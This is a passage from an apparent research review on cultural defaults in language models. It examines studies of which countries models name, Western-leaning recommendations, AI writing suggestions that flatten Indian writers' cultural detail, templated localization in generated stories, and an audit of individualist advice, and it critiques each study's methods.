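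Even with those mentions restored, Japan still leads the United States in English, with about 27 mentions per 100 questions against 19. But Japan's lead is less general than the study's title suggests. The fairest comparison uses the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, since neither country has an official language among them. The published counts for those languages add up to 10,368 mentions of Japan and 8,782 of the United States, and each country leads in 11 of the 22. Japan was well ahead in Russian, German and Chinese, while the United States led in Swahili, Hausa and Amharic.

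A ranking of individual countries also cannot show whether models favor a region. In English, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy together received 3,116 mentions, slightly more than Japan. The results are evidence against the idea that these models always default to the United States, but much weaker evidence against a broader Western default.

Naming a place is also different from taking its habits for granted. Many CROQ questions ask about something distinctive, such as legends or traditional dances, and a writer who must illustrate "culture" may well pick a country known for its distinctive traditions. The *CULTURE-GEN* results suggest that models tend to leave Western habits unlabelled. If so, a model could choose Japan as an example because it treats American life as ordinary. A model that names Japan doesn't necessarily endorse Japanese values either, because the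 places and norms it defaults to can come from different cultures. Training also partly explains the choice of Japan, since the concentration on Japan and the United States mostly appeared during supervised fine-tuning.

### Metaphors with no country attached

The metaphors that Chang and colleagues collected from Gemini 3 Flash avoid one of these problems, because the prompt did not ask the model to name a place. As the permutation test showed, the unmarked metaphors leaned towards the American ones for some concepts only. The detailed results are:

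| Concept | Unmarked metaphors closer to the American ones than to those for | Unmarked metaphors closer to another country's than to the American ones |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | – |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | – |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |
| Success | – | Japan |
| Family | – | – |

The metaphors from prompts that named no place were not significantly closer to the American metaphors than to the Japanese ones for any of the five concepts, and for the concept of success they were closer to the Japanese ones. With 20 metaphors per condition, the test could miss a modest difference, so this doesn't show that they are equally close to both. Still, a general contrast between West and East describes the results poorly.

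Clay pots recurred in the Indian metaphors for death, and the vast majority of the Chinese ones described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The average distance between two metaphors was 0.066 in the Indian set and 0.076 in the Chinese set, compared with 0.228 for metaphors about freedom when the prompt named no country. Naming a country sometimes made the model less inventive, which may partly explain the lean in the death metaphors.

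The unmarked metaphors were often poetic and contained no symbols of any particular culture, so a reader would probably not have recognised them as American. If they reflect a default, it lies in how the model portrays time or death, which a count of cultural markers would miss.

### Recommendations for a user who gives no details

A request for a film, a hotel or a pair of shoes is closer to ordinary use. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) tested the films that Google's Gemma 3 12B recommended to new users, for whom a system has no viewing history. Some prompts also included a nationality or religion.

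| Description of the user | Western share of recommended films |
|---|---|
| none | 91.3% |
| an American | 94.0% |
| a German | 91.3% |
| a British | 89.3% |
| a Buddhist | 93.3% |
| a Muslim | 85.3% |
| a Chinese | 48.0% |
| an Asian | 45.3% |
| a Japanese | 22.0% |

The model recommended the same proportion of Western films to a user with no description as to a German user. It gave a Japanese user a mostly non-Western list, so a lack of knowledge of non-Western films cannot fully explain the result. It did not do the same for a Buddhist user, although most Buddhists live in Asia.

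Whether 91 percent is too high depends on what it is compared with. Hollywood films have large audiences in many countries, and a list that people compiled for an unknown viewer might also be mostly Western. Without such a list, the most informative part of the study is the comparison with stated nationalities, which shows that users who give no nationality get recommendations similar to those for users who say they are Western.

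*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) covered ten topics, including airlines, hotel chains, running shoes, electric cars and travel destinations. GPT-4o wrote more than 2,000 questions for nine types of user, defined by interests such as saving money, health or the environment, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models answered them. GPT-4o then extracted the top five recommendations from each answer, repeating the extraction five times and combining the results by majority vote.

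GPT and Gemini strongly favoured American companies and places for every type of user. DeepSeek's choices were more balanced but still showed geographic preferences. When asked which airlines have the best reputation for punctuality, GPT-4o listed Delta, Alaska and Hawaiian, followed by Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways. American firms are large in many of these markets, so some American lead would be expected even from a neutral adviser. But Rienecker and colleagues argue that the models gave American names more prominence than their global competitive position justifies.

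In their study, DeepSeek's recommendations were less American than those of the two US-developed models, but in CROQ it named the United States more often than GPT-4o mini did. The two results are compatible because the methods differ. CROQ excludes English prompts when it counts American mentions, and its prompts ask for a place to describe, while recommendation prompts ask for the best option.

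Ratings of music show a similar hierarchy, although these prompts named the countries. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025), models scored aspects of each country's musical culture. They gave Western countries, above all the United States, the highest scores on almost every aspect, and gave Asian and African countries much lower ones. The exception was tradition, on which India tended to score higher. Changing the language of the prompt had little effect, and Chinese prompts did not clearly favour China. In *CULTURE-GEN*, models similarly attached the label "traditional" to Asian and African countries.

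Some everyday defaults differ from American habits. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with 100 online workers in the United States on 30 tasks. When asked to work out a restaurant bill with tip, GPT-3.5 regularly added less than 10 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and the American workers averaged nearly 20 percent. On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the workers. A model can recommend U.S. airlines without matching how Americans behave, so a lean found in one kind of request may not appear in another.

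### What happens when people write with a model's suggestions

Defaults also affect people who never ask for a recommendation. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indian and 58 American participants, recruited online, who had always lived in the country where they were born. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite celebrity or public figure, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

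The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote unaided. Whenever a writer in the first group paused for a tenth of a second, the program requested a continuation of up to ten words and showed it in grey, and the writer could press Tab to accept it. The instructions to GPT-4o gave the topic but did not mention a culture.

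The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first celebrity it suggested was almost always Western, and never matched the person an Indian participant ended up writing about. Once a text contained Indian details, the suggestions became more Indian.

Indian participants nevertheless used the suggestions more. In an average task, they accepted 25 percent of the suggestions shown, compared with 19 percent for Americans, and suggested text made up 53 percent of their writing, compared with 42 percent. They also had to change accepted suggestions somewhat more often. Average completion times fell by 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans, but each accepted suggestion sped Indians up less.

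People chose much the same subjects with suggestions as without them. Among the Indian participants, three of 24 wrote about Christmas without suggestions and five of 36 did with them. The number who wrote about sushi rose from zero to three, and the share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54 to 44 percent. With groups this small, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

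The descriptions changed more. An unaided essay on Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, mentioned worship of the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and the worship of cows. One written with suggestions mentioned lamps and fireworks but focused on family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth. An unaided essay on biryani, a spiced rice dish, included the Malabar style of cooking, nutmeg, raita and lemon pickle, while an assisted one described the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these essays, so any one contrast may reflect personal taste, but Agarwal and colleagues found the same loss of detail when they compared the assisted and unaided essays by hand.

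The researchers measured the change across all the texts by computing the similarity of embeddings for every Indian–American pair of texts on the same topic. The average rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. The reported significance is overstated, because the test treats 6,960 pairs as independent although only 118 people wrote the texts. A classifier trained to tell Indian from American writers also became less accurate with suggestions, falling from 90.6 to 83.5 percent, which supports the finding.

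Greater similarity between Indian and American texts does not by itself show which group's writing changed. Suggestions also made Americans write more like one another, so part of the change was that everyone drifted towards GPT-4o's phrasing. To find the direction, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from each country with unaided texts from the other. Suggestions brought Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American texts, and American texts 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian texts. The effect was larger for Indians, but both effects are small.

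The emails changed most. A classifier identified the writer's country in 82.9 percent of the emails written without suggestions and 60 percent of those written with them. The second figure is barely better than always answering "Indian", which would have been right for 36 of the 65 assisted writers, or about 55 percent. Better grammar does not seem to explain the change, since a grammar check across all the texts found that errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

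Agarwal and colleagues chose the email to bring out implicit values, such as how a person addresses a superior. But the most common suggestions were stock phrases such as "finds you well" and "request a two-week". These phrases alone can make two emails look alike, so it is unclear whether the Indian writers also changed their reasons for needing leave or the deference they showed to the boss.

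## What do model-written stories take for granted?

A story reveals more about norms than an email asking for leave, because the writer has to decide what the characters want, what goes wrong and what counts as a happy ending. Researchers usually put a nationality in the prompt, then change it and check what stays the same. This may be a default norm, but it may also come from the genre or the wording of the prompt.

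### One plot for 236 nationalities

Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers of the University of Bergen studied 11,800 stories for *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. In January 2025, they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities. They counted words across the whole set, read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, and sampled those for many other countries.

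In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful life in the city and returns to the small town where she grew up. A childhood friend or an elderly neighbour tells her about the town's problem, which is a drought, people moving away, or a developer who wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town recovers its pride in its heritage, and she decides to stay. Of the 50 American titles, 23 begin with "The Last Train".

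The heroine of the Norwegian stories is usually called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin, and she lives in or has just returned to a village by a fjord. She walks into the forest and meets a spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and in most of the stories she rallies the village. In a Ghanaian story, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. Some Indian protagonists want to leave their village for an education, but many of them return.

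Serious conflict mostly stays in the background. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and tell their story through art and music until a peace agreement lets them go home. The opponents in Israeli stories are masked individuals or hotel developers, and a festival or a shared artwork usually wins the neighbours over. Romance is almost absent everywhere.

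In this plot, things turn out well for characters who stay attached to a place, respect their elders and reconcile, while ambition in the city is a source of stress. Rettberg and Wigers describe this as a preference for stability over change. The plot is harder to place on the individualism–collectivism scale. The community comes first in the ending, but one person saves it, and nobody orders her to stay. In such a story, the applicant with the job offer abroad would probably come home, but by choice, and two coders could reasonably give that ending opposite scores.

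Rettberg and Wigers note that the plot resembles the television films of the US company Hallmark. The New York Times analysed 424 of these films and found that in 40 percent the protagonist returns to the small town of her childhood. Rettberg and Wigers also contrast the Norwegian stories with the folk tales about Askeladden, who leaves an oppressive family, wins a princess and half a kingdom by cunning, and never goes back. Recent Norwegian fiction would be a fairer comparison than folk tales. Homecomings and village festivals are also common in stories from well outside the United States, so the resemblance to Hallmark films at most suggests that the plot is American.

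A request for a "Norwegian story" may itself call for a story about Norwegian heritage. Rettberg and Wigers raise this possibility, and they could have tested it with the 50 stories they generated with no nationality in the prompt. If those stories also ended with a revived tradition, the plot would be a default of the model; otherwise, the nationality word would be the more likely cause. The article does not describe what the 50 stories contain.

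Some evidence about what models write when the prompt mentions no nation comes from newer models. AInauten's *The curious case of Elias Thorne* summarises a Cornell study of 20,000 stories that four current models wrote from simple prompts. The name Elias appeared in 26.5 percent of them, and 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words, including Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse and clockmaker. These settings look old-fashioned and vaguely European, but they don't suggest any one country. They also don't clearly match the homecoming plot, which is a reason to be careful about treating that plot as the default.

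### Do countries with similar values get similar stories?

In an earlier study, *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) approached the question through human surveys. They had six models write children's stories on 35 topics, such as honesty, farm animals and school, for a child of each of 193 nationalities. Stories for different nationalities differed more than repeated stories for the same nationality did. In GPT-3.5's stories, the most distinctive words for India included Raj, Arjun, temple and peacock, and those for the United States included Tommy, Lily and Jake.

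If the variation went deeper than names, countries with similar values should get similar stories. To test this, Bhatt and Diaz took each country in turn and ranked the others twice, once by how many word sequences their stories shared with that country's stories, and once by how close their human survey scores were to that country's scores. The survey scores came from either Hofstede's six dimensions (94 countries) or 249 World Values Survey questions (64 countries).

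They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of countries and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose India is the anchor, and the other countries rank from most to least similar as Norway, Nepal, Brazil by story and Nepal, Brazil, Norway by values. Nepal is ahead of Brazil in both rankings, but the order of the other two pairs, Norway and Nepal and Norway and Brazil, differs. One matching pair minus two differing pairs, divided by three pairs in total, gives (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. A score of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0 means no relation. Bhatt and Diaz used a variant called τc, which adjusts for ties and gives the same result when there are none.

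The paper plots the coefficients for each model without listing the values, and all are close to 0. The median for stories was slightly positive for every model with Hofstede's scores, but slightly negative for most models with the World Values Survey. The relation is too weak to support a conclusion, since its sign depends on which survey is used.

The result is limited as evidence about values. The similarity measure counts shared word sequences, so two countries' stories can score as dissimilar because their names and foods differ, even if they teach the same lesson. A story about farm animals also leaves little room for views on authority or family duty. Bhatt and Diaz nevertheless conclude that tests of what models know about cultural values don't predict how the models write. They may be right, but they didn't give the models a questionnaire, so their experiment can't show whether a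 model's stories match its survey answers.

### Taking the cultural markers out

The follow-up study, *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* by Shaily Bhatt, Supriti Vijay and colleagues, examines what is left of a story without its names and foods. It distinguishes two ways of adapting a story to a country. Templated localization adds the country's cultural markers to a story whose plot and values stay the same for every country. Holistic localization also changes the plot, themes and values.

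The researchers kept the children's-story prompt and the 193 nationalities but added 90 topics, for a total of 125. The new topics, such as corruption and recognition, come from the World Values Survey, Hofstede's work and a theory of moral psychology. Five models each wrote five stories per prompt, about 603,000 in all.

The method is easier to follow on two invented stories of 11 words each:

- India: "Priya found a purse near the temple and gave it back."
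- Norway: "Ingrid found a purse near the fjord and gave it back."

The first step scores how strongly each word is tied to each nationality, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(w, c) = log[ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ] / −log p(w, c)

Here p(w, c) is the chance that a word picked at random from the whole collection is w and comes from a story for country c. The fraction divides this by what the chance would be if words and countries were unrelated. "Temple" occurs once among the 22 words, and half of all the words are in the Indian story, so its fraction is (1/22) / (1/22 × 1/2) = 2 and its score is log 2 / log 22 = 0.22. "Purse" occurs once in each story, so its fraction is (1/22) / (2/22 × 1/2) = 1 and its score is 0. "Priya" also scores 0.22, and every other word in the Indian story scores 0.

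The second step replaces the top k percent of words for each country with a blank. The two stories together contain 13 different words, so blanking two for each country sets k at about 15 percent. Both stories then read "___ found a purse near the ___ and gave it back."

Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues then used a classifier trained to identify the country from the original stories. They ran it at every whole-number value of k from 0 to 99 to find the point where it did no better than guessing. In the example it reaches that point at once, because the two texts are now identical.

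Finally, they measured how similar the remaining texts are, since stories can become unrecognisable without becoming alike. One measure is the number of four-word sequences that two stories share, divided by the number that appear in either. The original Indian and Norwegian stories have eight sequences each and share three ("found a purse near", "a purse near the" and "and gave it back"), or 3/13 = 23 percent. With the blanks in place, they share all eight, or 100 percent. Under this test, holistic localization should look more like a Norwegian story that reads "Ingrid told nobody about the money until spring", which has no sequence in common with the Indian one once her name is removed.

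The table gives the real results. Its middle columns show the average share of four-word sequences that stories on the same topic for different nationalities have in common.

| Model | Vocabulary blanked before the classifier fails | Different nationalities, original | Different nationalities, markers blanked | Different nationalities, random words blanked | Same nationality, markers blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
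| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The classifier could tell the countries apart using between 9 and 17 percent of the vocabulary. These percentages count each different word once, however often it appears, so they don't show how much of an average story's text was removed.

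Some of the repeated phrases are close to templates. "There lived a young boy named ___" appeared for all 193 nationalities, and "___ became a role model" for 192. "Loved to play ___" was used for 58, with baseball in the blank for Americans, cricket for Indians and hockey for Canadians. In a phrase about the name of a school, the South Korean entry was "hanbok", a traditional dress.

Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues conclude that localization is mainly templated, but the classifier result alone does not establish this. They trained the classifier on complete stories, in which names reveal the country, so it could classify them without learning subtler differences. A classifier trained on the blanked stories might have found some. The last column of the table suggests it would, because stories for the same nationality remain more alike than stories for different ones.

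The rise in similarity is also partly built into the method. Replacing both "Priya" and "Ingrid" with the same blank will make almost any two stories match slightly better. Blanking random words tends to make them match less, because it breaks up phrases the stories already share, so the contrast between the two is not surprising. The similarities are also small. Blanking the markers in the invented example revealed a perfect template, but the real stories still had less than 4 percent of their sequences in common, so they rarely share whole paragraphs.

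The ratio between the last column and the column for different nationalities with markers blanked is more persuasive. Stories for different countries were 71 to 89 percent as similar to each other as stories for the same country were. Without the markers, then, a story for an Indian child resembles one for a Norwegian child almost as much as it resembles another story for an Indian child. This fits the homecoming plot that Rettberg and Wigers found by reading, but neither study shows how much two countries' stories ought to differ.

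Some markers match offensive national stereotypes. The researchers compared the markers with a published list of stereotypes that people in the countries concerned had rated for offensiveness. For GPT-4o mini, 61 countries had at least one match, and in 19 of these, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the matches were offensive on average, such as "violent" for Syria. But matches made up less than 2 percent of any country's markers, and the method ignores context, so a story about a child escaping violent men would also count as a match.

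### What Indian readers notice

Counting words can't show whether the details in a story are right, so Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, asked local people to judge them. They gave 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages in India five stories each about their own place, in English or one of 13 Indian languages. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the 540 stories.

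The annotators marked each error and assigned it to one of seven categories. The researchers had developed these categories from earlier discussions and surveys with 24 people about stories by GPT-4. Those participants had objected to a whole city buzzing over one family's wedding and to a temple priest called Father Thomas. They also noticed details that were accurate but too obvious, such as filter coffee in every South Indian home, and one of them said, "I would say the writer is not from India."

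The annotators found at least one error in 88 percent of the stories, and 5.4 per story on average. These include errors in spelling, grammar and logic as well as cultural inaccuracies. English stories had 0.8 cultural inaccuracies on average. Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56 percent more errors in total than English stories, and those in languages with less text online had about four times as many as English stories, mainly because of bad grammar and wording. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more error than those set in the largest cities.

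A model can avoid such errors by leaving out cultural detail. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest errors per story (3.5) but also the fewest culturally specific items (46). Gemini 2.5 Pro had slightly more errors (3.9) and almost twice as many such items (87), and the annotators rated its stories the most relatable (4.1 out of 5). Ranking the models by error count alone would therefore put the one with the least cultural detail first.

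To find out whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, Bhagat and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn the marked errors into separate questions, which 61 people then checked and corrected. For example, an annotator had objected to a story in which pakhala, a dish of fermented rice, was served at a wedding. The resulting question was which of three dishes from the state of Odisha is not usually served at wedding feasts. All six models answered all 1,683 questions, and the researchers also scored each model on the questions that came from its own errors.

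| Model | English, all questions | English, own errors | Indian languages, all questions | Indian languages, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 69% | 72% | 41% | 37% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 71% | 58% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 74% | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 87% | 66% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 78% | 74% | 72% |

In English, the models correctly answered 71 to 87 percent of the questions about things they had got wrong in stories. Bhagat and colleagues infer that most errors don't come from missing knowledge. The inference is sound for English but probably somewhat too strong. About 43 percent of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, which allows lucky guesses, and a question about wedding dishes raises a point that a writer filling out a menu might never consider. In the Indian languages, the models missed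 about 40 percent of the questions, so missing knowledge could still plausibly explain many errors.

*TALES* can't show which norms the stories favour. One of its prompts asks for a young person "torn between a traditional cultural value and their personal desire", which is very close to the applicant's situation, but the annotators marked errors and did not record whether the character followed tradition or desire. Another prompt describes a teenager who feels cut off from their roots until a school project about a local hero changes something. If the resulting story ended with a return to tradition, that ending would come from the researchers' prompt as much as from the model.

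### Three Indian traditions

"Indian" is a broad label, and a model might reproduce particular storytelling traditions better than it reproduces a generic Indian story. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) tested three very different traditions: the epic of Pabuji, a cattle-protecting hero of the Rajasthan desert; Tamil Sangam poetry, which is about two thousand years old; and Bengali village tales from an 1883 collection. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 short texts in these traditions, and Rathore compared the texts' embeddings with those of 42 authentic passages in English translation.

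The texts' average cosine similarity was 0.55 to 0.66 with their own tradition and 0.41 to 0.56 with the other two, so the models distinguished between the traditions. Rathore also averaged each model's texts for each tradition and found similarities of 0.52 to 0.66 between the averages, which he reads as partial homogenisation.

That reading depends on how similar the authentic traditions are to one another on the same scale, which he doesn't report. Averaging nine texts also removes much of what is particular to each, which tends to raise the similarity. Some of the closeness to the right tradition may be superficial, because the Rajasthani prompts contained names such as Pabuji and Marwar that also occur in the authentic passages.

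Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali lowered the similarity to the authentic texts by 0.11 to 0.27. The reference passages were in English and the embedding model was trained mainly on English, so a faithful Tamil poem could score badly just because it was in Tamil. The drop therefore doesn't show that models know these traditions better in English. Rathore acknowledges this problem and did not test any of the differences for statistical significance.

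### What human writing would have to show

Children's stories in many countries are short and usually have a clear lesson and a kind ending. When a model gives an Indian and a Norwegian child the same story about honesty, it may be following these conventions, and many parents in both countries might not object. Also, almost all the stories in the two largest collections are in English, and a request in Norwegian might have produced different plots.

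Part of the sameness seems to be a general feature of AI fiction. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared the narrative choices in stories by people and by models, leaving style aside. According to *AI fiction has a plot fingerprint*, a summary of the results, 47 percent of the AI stories ended with a character's inner acceptance, compared with 27 percent of the human ones, and 79 percent had no subplot, compared with 57 percent. A preference for acceptance would produce many endings like those of the homecoming stories, whatever the country. But this comparison of models with people doesn't show whether the models' choices are closer to those of American or Indian writers.

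Settling that would require people in several countries, such as Norway, India, Ghana and the United States, to write stories from the prompts the models received. Pohl, writing for the University of California, describes a small precedent in which the researcher Nina Beguš collected 250 stories from people and 80 from AI tools for the same kind of task and found the human ones richer and more varied. A cross-cultural version would need writers working in their own languages, with no nationality in the prompt, and coders who don't know whether a person or a model wrote each story. The coders would record whether the protagonist leaves or returns, who solves the problem, and whether tradition or personal desire prevails.

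If the human stories differed between countries much more than the model's did, the model's stories would be leaving out real differences. If the human stories differed just as little, the shared plot would be a result of the task. The plot would count as Western only if the model's stories were closer to those of the American and Norwegian writers than to those of the Indian and Ghanaian ones. The same human stories would also provide a baseline for the blanking method. The 71 to 89 percent ratio would be evidence of a template only if the human stories, translated into one language and treated in the same way, had a clearly lower ratio.

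## Whose norms does the advice follow?

People may act on advice, so its default norms matter more directly than those of a story. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated classifier on conversations with Claude models and found that about 6 percent were requests for personal guidance, for example on whether to take a job or what to do about a partner. Researchers have studied whose norms the replies to such requests follow by comparing them with national survey averages, the replies people prefer, and what people expect an answer to mention.

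### An audit of ten dilemmas

The independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata made the first of these comparisons in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered ten personal dilemmas that end with "What should I do?" The people asking are:

- a student who hates the degree their parents chose and borrowed money for;
- a newly married woman whose husband expects her to give up her career;
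- an employee who is certain that a manager's decision is wrong;
- someone whose family is planning their marriage to a person they feel nothing for;
- an unhappy spouse with young children;
- an eldest child with a career opportunity abroad and ageing parents at home;
- someone with severe anxiety whose family objects to therapy;
- someone whose chance to present their work clashes with a religious event;
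- a patient who doubts the treatment a doctor has prescribed;
- someone who discovers that a close relative is harming other people.

The eldest child's problem is close to that of the applicant whose parents oppose a job abroad.

For nine countries, each dilemma came in three versions: in the country's main language with no country named, in that language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with the same sentence. The United States had only one version, in English with no country named. Each of the 10 dilemmas therefore had 28 versions, and putting them all to three models gave 840 answers.

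Two LLM judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores. He then subtracted an anchor from each average. The anchor is the country's mean answer to a related World Values Survey question, rescaled to run from 1 to 5. A positive gap means the advice is more individualist than the anchor.

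The mean gap was +0.76 overall, +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The table gives the mean advice scores and the gap for each country. The paper states the gaps for Nigeria, India, Germany and Japan, and the others are calculated from its published scores and anchors.

| Country | Main language, no country named | Main language, country named | English, country named | Gap |
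|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | +0.89 |
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | +0.68 |
| United States | 4.23 | – | – | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | +0.17 |
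| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata says the gaps are largest for Nigeria and India, but by these figures Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. Advice to Indian users was the least individualist, at about 3, the middle of the scale. The gap for the United States is nearly as large as India's, so if the anchors are right, the advice is also too individualist for Americans.

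The gaps also varied by subject and were largest for the married woman's career (+1.85), the arranged marriage (+1.78) and the unhappy marriage (+1.44). The gap was −0.26 for the employee who disagrees with a manager, so the advice there was more deferential than the anchor.

### Testing the subtraction

The paper illustrates its method with India and the married woman's career. A reply that scores 3.9, set against an anchor of 2.08, gives

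3.9 − 2.08 = +1.82

The figure of 2.08 is India's average over all five survey questions in the audit. For women's careers, the paper's list of anchors gives India 1.00, which would make the gap +2.90. The reported mean gap for India matches the listed anchors, so the example describes the calculation incorrectly.

A deeper problem with subtracting one number from the other is that a 3.9 is a judge's opinion of a piece of advice, while the anchor summarises what a population told interviewers about a general attitude. Putting both on a scale from 1 to 5 doesn't make a 3 on one equal to a 3 on the other. The comparison could still show whether countries with more individualist anchors get more individualist advice. That relationship was weak, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.42 across the ten countries, and not statistically significant.

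The anchors appear to come from the wrong questions. The audit identifies its five survey items by number, but in the World Values Survey's master questionnaire for the same wave, four of those numbers refer to questions on other subjects.

| Item | What the audit takes it to measure | What the questionnaire asks |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | religion | how important religion is in the respondent's life |
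| Q31 | obedience | whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q45 | divorce | whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
| Q71 | deference to authority | confidence in the government |
| Q75 | gender roles | confidence in universities |

The anchors suggest that the error goes beyond the numbering. On the "divorce" item, Germany scores 2.35, about the same as India (2.39) and far below South Korea (3.67), which would be strange if the item measured acceptance of divorce. The questionnaire also has a much better match for the eldest child's dilemma in Q38, which asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

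The rescaling is doubtful too. According to the paper, it uses the formula

anchor = 1 + 4 × (mean answer − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

An anchor of exactly 1.00 or 5.00 would then mean that every respondent in a country chose the same extreme answer. Yet India has 1.00 on Q75, China has 1.00 on Q71, and Japan has 5.00 on both Q6 and Q45. In the World Values Survey (2024) data file for the United States, the unweighted mean answer to Q71 is 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4. The formula converts this to 3.6, but the audit lists 4.10. The calculation probably used the lowest and highest national averages as its end points. If so, an anchor shows where a country stands relative to others, and subtracting it from an advice score has no clear meaning.

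These problems undermine the result for Japan in particular. Japan has the highest anchor for individualism of the ten countries, at 4.07 against 3.52 for the United States, whereas Morling and Lamoreaux found American cultural products more individualistic than Japanese ones. Japan's high score comes mostly from the items on religion and respect for authority, and a person can be secular without putting personal choice before family. Jeripity Venkata infers that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of a group-minded Japan. But advice to Japanese users averaged 3.7, the same as advice to Chinese and Mexican users, so the unusual figure for Japan is its anchor.

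### What remains of the audit

The advice scores are informative on their own because they don't depend on the anchors. Adding the anchors back to the gaps gives mean scores of about 4.3 for the woman's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.9 for the unhappy marriage, against 3.1 for the dispute with the manager. The contrast between marriage and work is therefore real, though at work the models were close to balanced rather than collectivist. Their caution may not reflect deference either. The employee says that objecting openly could seriously damage their career, so advice to be cautious could also serve the employee's own interests.

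The 30 answers to English prompts that name no country are the relevant ones for cultural defaults. They averaged 4.23, clearly on the individualist side. Jeripity Venkata designed only these 30, the American set, as a baseline. But the Nigerian prompts were also in English, so another 30 answers came from the same text with no country named, and these averaged 4.17. The remaining 780 answers all follow a cue of some kind, so the audit is mainly a study of how models adapt.

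The Nigerian answers also give the cleanest test of the effect of naming a country, because the language stays the same. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score by 0.4 points. Changing the language without naming a country had a large effect only in Hindi, where the score was about a point lower than in English. Scores in the other languages were between 3.90 and 4.10.

When the prompts named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was also more individualist, by 0.09 points, but that difference was not statistically significant. The effects are small, and the evidence for them is modest. With three tests, a common correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.0167. Gemini's p-value of 0.034 is above that threshold, and Claude's 0.017 is borderline.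 The translations came from Google Translate, which may have changed how forceful or deferential a prompt sounded.

Nobody checked the LLM judges against human readers. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.575, which is adequate for comparing averages but poor for judging any single answer. The judges were also given the user's country, so they could have scored the same words differently for an Indian and an American. The American and Nigerian averages for identical prompts were close, which suggests that this effect was small, at least for that pair.

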